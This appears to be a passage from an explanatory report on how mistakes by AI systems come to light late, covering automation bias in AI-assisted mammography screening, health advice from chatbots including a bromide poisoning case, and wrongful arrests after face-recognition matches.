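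The experiment used a simulated AI system, and no patient depended on the ratings. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table compares wrong advice with correct advice, not with unaided reading. Part of the gap may therefore come from the help that correct suggestions gave.

As Sánchez objects, the error rate was also unrealistically high, at least for missed cancers. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review covering 447,676 examinations, reports a proportion of false negatives between 0.02% and 0.12%, depending on how high a risk score must be to count as suspicious, but a proportion of false positives between 11% and 72%. Radiologists who work with such a system therefore get almost no practice at catching the cancers it misses, though they often have to dismiss its false alarms.

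### Experiments with real software

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error with a commercial AI system. Ten readers from Britain's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again with AI six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the system had missed. The readers' median detection rate for these fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images with AI, 0.44 compared with 0.47.

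The set also included 14 healthy women for whom the system had raised a false alarm. Readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of these women with AI, compared with 21% without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists are sensibly sceptical of AI warnings.

Another explanation is that the software's marks reassured readers. It marked any area it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's images with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm about her without AI, but only two did with it. Readers may have taken a score of 35 to mean that cancer was unlikely. If so, the software made them less inclined to recall anyone, which prevents false alarms but also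 causes missed cancers.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a larger experiment with a similar result. It used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a pair of radiologists discussed any that either reader had flagged. When they repeated the process with AI, they recalled 71 fewer healthy women. They also missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found 16 they had missed without it, so they found 23 fewer cancers overall. The second reader and the discussion did not prevent this, perhaps because everyone saw the same AI output.

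The effect could be smaller in routine screening. The radiologists didn't know that half the women had cancer, but they seem to have sensed it, because without AI they cleared only 67% of the healthy women, while the radiologists who originally screened the same women had cleared 98%. The AI helped partly by bringing unusually suspicious readers closer to normal practice.

One proposed remedy is to have radiologists form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* calls this the cheapest protection, but an experiment Pesapane led suggests it protects very little. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms with a system whose suggestions the researchers had shifted by one category in 30% of cases. The radiologists followed a wrong suggestion 36.1%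 of the time when it appeared first. When they gave their own rating first, they still changed a correct rating to match the wrong suggestion in 33.9% of cases.

Heatmaps, which colour the areas of the image that most influenced the system, roughly halved both rates. However, the radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, after reading the same images twice, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. The size of the effect is also uncertain because only six radiologists took part.

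### The Swedish trial

The best evidence from real screening comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read with or without AI.

In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The system could mark suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists first looked at the images without these marks, but they already knew the risk score, so even their first look was not independent of the AI. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide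 which group's mammograms to read.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
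| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings. It had 82 interval cancers, compared with 93 in the standard group. This difference could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents it as fewer missed cancers. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did.

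The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it needs some care too. The trial could calculate sensitivity only from cancers that somebody eventually found:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

For the AI group this gives 6.4 / 7.95, or 80.5%. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining 1.2 were probably tumours that standard reading would have found at the next screening. Some might never have harmed the woman, and detecting such tumours is called overdiagnosis.

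Unlike other false alarms, overdiagnosis does not come to light quickly. The biopsy correctly shows cancer, the woman is treated, and nobody can tell afterwards that she didn't need treatment. In Lång and colleagues' interim analysis of 80,033 women, the AI group had 41 more cancers detected than the standard group. Of these, 22 were in situ, meaning that they had not grown into the surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never do. Lund University describes the additional cancers in the full trial as mostly small invasive ones, which is more reassuring. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

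### Why the trial took so long

The researchers knew how many false alarms AI-supported reading caused and how many extra cancers it found years before they knew how many cancers it missed. For the interim analysis, they first checked the regional cancer registry in September 2022, about six weeks after the last of those 80,033 women had enrolled. The registry's records lagged, so they also went through the files of every recalled woman.

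When radiologists cleared a woman, no record yet showed whether they had missed a cancer. The researchers could have given each cleared woman a more sensitive examination, at great expense, or waited for symptoms. They waited two years for each woman, and the results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman had enrolled. The trial also had to be large, because at its rates a study with 1,000 women in each group would expect only one or two interval cancers per group.

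A higher detection rate could not have settled the matter sooner, because an AI system might help radiologists find more slow-growing tumours while its low scores led them to overlook fast-growing ones. Pesapane recalls that American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of such software, known as computer-aided detection, before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit.

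Other programmes have reported finding more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection with AI rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark, and that in a German study of 463,094 women the rate was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it. These studies did not assign women at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. Detection rates also do not directly measure how many cancers were missed.

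### Why the trial doesn't contradict the experiments

The experiments measured how readers perform when the AI is wrong, whereas MASAI measured their results across all readings, and the AI was presumably right in most of those. Suppose a system marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses 10. If readers' detection rate for those 10 falls from 71% to 39%, as in Taib's experiment, they miss about three more cancers. If the marks raise their detection rate for the other 90 from 74% to 84%, they find nine more. The programme then finds about six more cancers overall, even though the AI has made its readers much worse at catching its mistakes. Skitka's students likewise did better overall with a computer aid, while missing events they would have noticed without it.

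The 84% is an assumption, but radiologists do tend to benefit from real software. Another RSNA release describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer.

MASAI's results also come from one particular way of working. Two radiologists still read the riskiest tenth of the mammograms, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The trial did not record how often radiologists missed a cancer they would have found if the risk score had not been low, so some women in the AI group may have been worse off than with standard reading, and neither they nor their doctors could know.

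### How a programme learns what it missed

Radiologists get far more feedback about false alarms than about missed cancers. Twelve of the 16 radiologists in MASAI read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At the trial's rates, radiologists would recall about 100 of 5,000 screened women, and within weeks roughly three quarters of those recalled would turn out not to have cancer. About eight of the women they clear would develop an interval cancer, and if the Swiss proportion holds, two or three of those would have had visible signs. The radiologist would hear about these a year or more later, if at all. Radiologists could learn from this uneven feedback to recall fewer women, although none of these studies tested that.

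A woman who finds a lump may go to a hospital whose doctors have no reason to contact the radiologist who cleared her. The screening programme therefore has to compare its records with a registry of every cancer diagnosis in the region. Subelack and colleagues found 268 interval cancers among 151,233 women this way. Someone then has to retrieve the old images and judge whether the cancer was visible at the time. The AI system they tested could process only 119 of the 242 mammograms they selected, because some older machines produced incompatible images.

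The system gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51% of the potentially missed cancers, so it might have prompted a second look at about half of them. Among the interval cancers in which radiologists saw nothing suspicious, 13.4% scored that high. The share was also 13.4% among women without breast cancer, so at that threshold the system did no better than chance on those cancers, although Subelack and colleagues take the result as a sign that AI can help there too.

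Newer software is not necessarily better at detecting interval cancers, which emerge between screenings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. A developer who tested only on cancers found at screening would see the improvement but not that it failed to extend to interval cancers.

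A programme may already be using different software by the time it has counted its interval cancers. The radiologist Paola Clauser, who wrote the editorial on Taib's experiment that Hall quotes, warns that even experienced readers who are used to a reliable system may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends regularly testing the system on a separate set of mammograms that represents the local population. If these are old mammograms with known outcomes, the programme can get results without waiting two years. But like any benchmark, such a test doesn't measure the catch rate.

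Pesapane suggests that radiologists write a one-line note each time they overrule the AI or change their mind because of it, so that after a year they can see where it fails in their own department. They would still need each woman's outcome to know whether the radiologist or the AI was right. The log would also leave out every cancer that both overlooked, because there was no disagreement to record.

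## Medical advice from chatbots to the public

People who ask chatbots for medical advice usually have to notice mistakes themselves. A registry may reveal that a radiologist missed a cancer a year or two earlier, but nobody keeps a similar record of what chatbots tell people about symptoms such as headaches and rashes.

In the US, 32% of adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a health research organisation. OpenAI says more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

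### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed which of five levels of care was right, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

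Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK played the patient in one or two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a level of care and named every condition that had influenced their choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

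| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named a relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot, while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Chose the right level of care** | | | |
| Model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

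The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that it succeeded 40 to 50% of the time. It chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

The gap between 95% and 34.5% attracted the most attention, but the level of care matters more to a patient, and the gap on that measure was much smaller. The models alone chose the right level 56.3% of the time on average, compared with about 43% for participants, and for Llama 3 the difference could be due to chance. Someone who described every symptom and followed the advice exactly would still often have sought the wrong level of care.

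### Where the right answer got lost

Some of the loss happened before the chatbot gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. In a scenario about gallstones, one participant never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

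Doctors avoid this problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new patients at outpatient clinics. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched their final diagnosis.

Small omissions could change the advice completely. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in the scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and wrongly told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second participant had no way of knowing that mentioning the sudden onset would have changed the answer.

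CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to come from the users. The chatbots also made mistakes. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

An even larger loss came after the chatbot replied, when participants left out the relevant condition in roughly half or more of the cases in which the chatbot had named one. Some may not have been confused, since they earned £2.25 for the whole task and a few probably typed one condition and moved on.

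However, the answers participants did give suggest that they could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

A few participants caught errors. One steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and another seems to have held back a symptom on purpose to test the chatbot's suggestions. Others judged by tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more likely to say afterwards that they would recommend chatbots for medical questions.

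The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. A developer who tests a medical chatbot this way would miss much of the problem. Exam-style test scores did not predict the problem either.

People asking about their own symptoms may behave differently from people reading a scenario. They know their symptoms better and have more reason to keep asking questions, but they may also be frightened or in pain.

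### Newer models

OpenAI told CNA that it had phased out the model in the study and that its current models are much better at health questions, which is very likely true. But GPT-4o already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge would not have closed most of that gap. A newer model would help more by asking about missing symptoms and making the most important part of its advice hard to overlook.

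The closest trial to a repeat of the Oxford study with newer models is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. In this trial, 6,360 people read short medical scenarios and looked for answers with a search engine, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1. They answered both before and after using the tool, so the trial can measure how often people abandon a correct answer after using a chatbot, which the Oxford study could not. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

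Other tests of newer models leave out the human user. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions. It recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026). Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told KIOS that ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies but often misjudged how long a patient could wait in more complicated cases. A GP who co-wrote the Oxford study argues in *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* (Business Standard) that studies like this show that the same problems persist in newer models.

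Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test resembled an exam, because ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask questions. They wrote 17 scenarios and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a case of severe asthma, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

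The objection is a good one because patients read written advice rather than multiple-choice answers. The other results are less reassuring. Across all 17 scenarios, the models recommended the right urgency in 70.1% of free-text replies, up from 63.6% in the exam format, and two of the tested models did the grading. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the original study's prompts, it chose emergency care in only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of a diabetic ketoacidosis case.

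Both studies also used messages written by researchers, who know which symptoms matter. The results are therefore little evidence of whether newer models would get the missing detail from someone with a headache.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published by University of Washington doctors in August 2025, describes a 60-year-old man who had worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). He asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. For three months he used sodium bromide bought online instead of table salt, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

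Doctors once prescribed bromide as a sedative. Taking too much of it over a long period causes bromism, which can bring on paranoia and hallucinations. In the early 20th century, doctors linked nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions to bromism, but it is now rare.

*His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the man went to a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he did not mention taking any medicines or supplements, and his physical examination was normal. *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (El.kz, 2025) gives his chloride reading as 126, above the normal range of 98 to 108. A high reading is strange for someone avoiding chloride, but it probably occurred because common chloride tests also react to bromide.

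404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reports that he then began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and that the hospital held him in a psychiatric ward against his will. His doctors consulted poison control experts. According to Psychiatric Times (2025), the laboratory results did not point to bromism until the doctors learned of his long exposure to bromide.

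The doctors connected the man's symptoms to his diet about three months after he had changed it, when the harm had already begun. He had noticed that something was wrong and suspected poison, but he blamed his neighbour. His only feedback on the advice was his symptoms, which included the paranoia that led him to misinterpret them.

BOOM reports that the doctors could not verify the man's exchange with ChatGPT, so it is unclear how he phrased the question, whether the answer mentioned food and whether it included a warning. ChatGPT may have recommended eating bromide, or it may have named bromide as a substitute for chloride in some other use, such as cleaning, and the man may have applied that to his meals. The second possibility would be what Potts and Sudhof call a silent mismatch.

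Even a warning might not have stopped him. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), doctors examined ten replies in which GPT-5 had corrected a patient's false assumption. In three of them, the correction made up at most 5% of the text, and the rest answered the question anyway. For example, a model may advise against a dangerous diet and then explain how to monitor the diet's results.

### Why recovery misleads

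Doctors could eventually trace the symptoms of bromism to their cause, but most bad health advice doesn't produce such distinctive symptoms, because most everyday complaints go away whatever people do.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a complaint that will pass by itself in 950 of them and needs treatment in the other 50. A chatbot that tells everyone to rest at home gives dangerous advice to those 50, but the other 950 see its advice work. If one person asks about ten such complaints over the years, the chance that the advice never visibly fails is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After ten good outcomes, that person will probably trust the chatbot more, although it gives the same advice for serious and harmless illnesses.

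A useless remedy can also seem to work, because people tend to ask for help when they feel worst and often feel better a day or two later with or without it. The user then has a reason to take it again and recommend it to friends, and may never discover the error.

When a chatbot wrongly reassures someone who is ill, the error becomes apparent only if the illness gets worse. A user who relies on this feedback alone will nearly always notice the error only after harm has begun, if at all, because they may mistake the worsening for bad luck or a new illness. A false alarm is usually discovered sooner. If a chatbot sends a healthy person to an emergency department, a doctor can often rule out anything serious within hours.

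But a clear result doesn't prove that the advice was wrong. A sudden, severe headache deserves urgent attention even though it often turns out to be harmless. Outcomes are therefore poor evidence of whether the advice was sound, and users who want to know have to check it against another source before acting on it.

### How often people check

OpenAI tells people in its terms of use not to rely on its output as their only source, as Live Science notes. The evidence on whether they follow this advice comes from surveys, which record what people remember or are willing to admit.

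In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had checked the information elsewhere, while 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Yun and Bickmore see the lower rate of following advice as a sign of caution, and someone who ignores an answer has little reason to check it. But since only 12 people checked, at least 18 of the 30 who followed the advice did so without checking it.

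In March 2026, KFF found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year later saw a doctor or other health care provider. Among those who had used it for mental health advice, 42% followed up with a professional. These figures probably overstate how many people checked the AI's advice, because some may have already booked the appointment or never mentioned the chatbot. In a survey cited by TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?*, 39% feared that their doctor would judge them for using AI, which gives them a reason not to mention it.

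Many health questions don't need a doctor, so the 42% who did not follow up about their physical health weren't all careless. TechTarget also cites a narrower figure from an August 2026 survey of 1,250 insured adults, 15% of whom had acted on medical advice from AI without first consulting a doctor. Uninsured people may well do so more often. In KFF's March poll, 19% of those who used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason.

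Confidence may also discourage checking. KFF reported in June 2026 that most people who use AI or social media for health information are confident they can tell true information from false. But participants in the Oxford study did little better than chance at picking the correct conditions from a chatbot's suggestions, which gives reason to doubt that confidence.

### Evidence of benefit

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots. He told KIOS that their advice is much better than nothing, and that care is hard to afford and to get. The Oxford study is consistent with his view because it did not test people who had no source of advice. Its control group could search the web and read the National Health Service's website, and the study found that chatbots were no better than those sources.

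Chatbots may also do more good when a doctor's appointment follows soon after. More than half of recent users research health questions with AI before or after seeing a doctor, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). Google and a Boston hospital tested this arrangement with AMIE, an experimental system that asks patients about their symptoms and medical history and suggests possible diagnoses. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that 98 patients completed both a conversation with AMIE and an appointment in 2025. A doctor supervised every conversation and never had to stop one for safety, but the supervisors recorded one invented statement and added clarifications in five cases.

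AMIE's first suggestion matched the doctors' eventual diagnosis in 56% of cases, and one of its first seven did in 90%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. Doctors who had read AMIE's report before a visit described it as helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 responses. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether patients' health improved.

AMIE's questions address the first weakness in the Oxford study, because patients no longer have to guess which symptoms to mention. The second weakness remains because a patient who reads seven possible diagnoses still can't tell which one is right. But these patients talked to AMIE no more than five days before their appointment, and the clinic had already screened out emergencies. If AMIE misled someone, a doctor would see that patient within days, whereas three months passed before the man who ate bromide saw a doctor.

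## Face-recognition matches that led to wrongful arrests

The man who ate bromide fell ill from advice he had asked for himself. When a police officer relies on a wrong face-recognition match, the mistake harms someone else, who may first learn of it during the arrest. That person knows immediately that the police have the wrong suspect, but the officer may not accept this for months.

### How a search produces a suspect

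*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), written for a lawsuit against Detroit, explains how police use face recognition to search for an unknown person. They start with a probe image, a picture of that person, often from a security camera. The software converts the face into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with the templates of other pictures, such as mugshots and driving licence photos. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software lists the most similar pictures, highest score first, for an examiner to review.

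The score isn't the probability that two pictures show the same person. Some systems list only pictures above a minimum score, but others return a fixed number however low the scores are, so the examiner can get a full list even if the culprit isn't in the database. Large databases also contain many lookalikes. If one stranger's picture in a million resembled the probe image as closely as a real picture of the culprit would, the 49 million pictures in the Michigan database that King describes would include about 49 lookalikes.

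The examiner may then choose one candidate and send the name to a detective as a lead. It makes sense to count the detection delay from when the examiner names the wrong person, because a list of similar faces isn't false in itself.

Detectives often check a face-recognition match with a photo line-up, in which a witness looks at the suspect's picture among several others. The witness may repeat the software's mistake, because a man selected for looking like the culprit will look like the culprit to the witness too, and probably more so than the others in the line-up. In The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, says of such witnesses, "Of course they're going to pick him." A line-up is a separate test when police suspect someone for a reason other than his appearance, such as his car's number plate, because a witness who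 is only guessing then has a one in six chance of picking him from six photos.

Police can make the line-up less reliable by steering the witness. In August 2021, officers in the St. Louis area showed six photos to a security guard whom two men had beaten eight months earlier. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. He put aside the photo of Christopher Gatlin, whom the software had suggested, and pointed to another man. After a detective encouraged him to picture the men in a stocking cap, he chose Gatlin.

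Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024, after a judge watched a recording of the line-up and excluded the identification.

### Robert Williams, Detroit

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The police eventually arrested Robert Williams, who lived in a suburb. The dates come from King's report and the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed for Williams.

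| Date | Days since the match | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | 0 | Michigan State Police name Williams as a lead |
| 30 July 2019 | 141 | A security contractor picks his photo from a line-up |
| 25 August 2019 | 167 | Detroit police ask a magistrate for an arrest warrant |
| 9 January 2020 | 304 | Police arrest Williams outside his home |
| 10 January 2020 | 305 | Two investigators question him, and the jail later releases him |
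| 13 January 2020 | 308 | The detective on the case concludes that Williams is not the man in the video |
| 23 January 2020 | 318 | Prosecutors drop the charges |

According to the complaint, the two investigators realised the mistake when Williams held a picture of the thief next to his own face. The detection delay was therefore 305 days from the face-recognition match, ending one day after his arrest. The investigators told him they had no authority to release him, and he waited about eight more hours.

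There were warning signs on the day of the match. The state police used two search programs, and each returned 243 candidates. Williams was ninth on one list and missing from the other. The matching picture came from an expired driving licence. His current licence photo was also in the database but did not appear in the results. A separate FBI search returned no candidates. The examiner rated the probe image as poor and recorded that eight features, including the hairline, eyebrows and jaw, were obscured. A supervisor approved the match four minutes after receiving it.

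The line-up added almost no new evidence, because the security contractor had never seen the thief in person. She had watched the same video as the police and compared the six photos with a still from it. According to the complaint, a detective had also told her about the face-recognition match beforehand. A salesperson had spoken to the thief for about 25 seconds in good light but never took part in a line-up.

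Police could have discovered the error by visiting Williams and looking at him, or by asking where he had been. The complaint says he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. Detroit settled the lawsuit without admitting liability, so no court ruled on these allegations. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay $300,000.

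### Angela Lipps, Fargo

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from one of the fake cards through software from Clearview AI. The software returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away. The match came after the first thefts and before Fargo police obtained a warrant for her arrest. They had the warrant for weeks before they found her, according to a CNN report that Townhall quotes.

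US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, and she left jail that day, 163 days after her arrest. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations, so the match may not account for all of that time.

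Lipps's bank records cleared her by showing she was in Tennessee during the thefts. According to A&E, she says a five-minute conversation with a detective was enough to explain this. Police could have requested the records before seeking a warrant, and could have compared her with the bank's video even sooner. She says in her lawsuit that she has a neck tattoo and the thief did not.

The lawsuit also alleges that West Fargo police considered the same wrong match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it.

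Fargo's detectives also misunderstood which picture the software had searched for. In FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, says they wrongly assumed West Fargo had submitted surveillance camera images. A thief can put anyone's face on a fake card. If this card carried a photo of Lipps, the detectives drew the wrong conclusion from a correct match.

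Jason Vernau was wrongly arrested in Miami in 2024 and spent three days in jail. According to The Washington Post, the software correctly identified him in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque.

Lipps is suing Fargo and its detective for $10 million. They deny breaking the law and say that investigators used methods besides face recognition. The city acknowledges that its police had no written policy or in-house training on the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city has since asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

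### Known and unknown cases

In January 2025, the Washington Post counted eight wrongful arrests in the US. By September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project at New York University's law school put the number at 16 or more, Attack of the Fanboy reports. Some of these arrests take years to come to light, so the higher count doesn't mean that they are becoming more common. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler describe how Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, was arrested in 2021 for bank fraud committed in Maryland, where she had never been. She spent six months in jail, and the ACLU took her case to the Maryland police in 2026.

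Yu and Wessler, who both work for the ACLU, list 14 arrests. At least seven followed a line-up that seemed to confirm the match. They also name eight people whom an obvious check might have cleared:

- Three looked different from the suspect. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier.
- Four lived far from the crime, and police apparently did not investigate whether they could have been there.
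- Nijeer Parks had the wrong DNA and fingerprints, but police did not wait for the results.

Robert Williams, whose alibi nobody checked, and Jason Killinger, who was carrying identification, bring the total to at least ten of the 14. This share probably overstates how easy such errors are to find, because an innocent person with bank records from another state can prove the mistake, but someone who was home alone may never be able to and so may never appear on such a list.

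Seven of the eight people in the Post's count were Black. In 2019 federal tests, some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. The best algorithms now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, though a police department may not be using one of them.

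Nobody knows how many face-recognition searches American police run or how many of their errors remain undiscovered, because most departments don't have to report their use of the software and few keep records. The Washington Post found 75 departments that use it and obtained detailed enough records from 23. Of those, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. These figures don't give an error rate, because the 23 departments are not a random sample and some of the people they arrested may have been guilty.

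It is also unknown how often police catch a wrong match before it causes harm. They presumably discard many wrong leads before arresting anyone, as West Fargo police did, but these cases rarely become public. An innocent person may also plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence, which makes the match look correct. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, but nobody has independently tested its accuracy when officers choose from a list of candidates for a blurry image.

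### Why officers don't believe the suspect

A wrongly accused person knows the match is wrong, but a guilty suspect would usually deny the crime too, so officers have little reason to treat a denial as evidence of a bad match. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* describes the case of Robert Dillon, whom software matched to a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant. Dillon denied the accusation in December 2023. Police arrested him the following August, although he lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant.

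Even an identity document may not convince police that a face-recognition match is wrong. In September 2023, a casino's system in Reno, Nevada, matched Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger's driving licence had his photo and a different name from the banned man's, but the police officer suspected him of conspiring with someone at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and arrested him. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer testified in 2026 that the arrest should never have happened. Schwartz had explained away evidence of an AI error in much the same way when he decided that a court case he couldn't find must be unpublished.

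Suspects often don't know that software selected them, so they and their lawyers can't challenge the search. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Miami police told fewer than 7% of defendants, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI.

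Evidence that would have exposed the error can also disappear during the delay. Gatlin thinks he was at home with his family on the day of the attack, but police first approached him eight months later, when he could no longer prove it.

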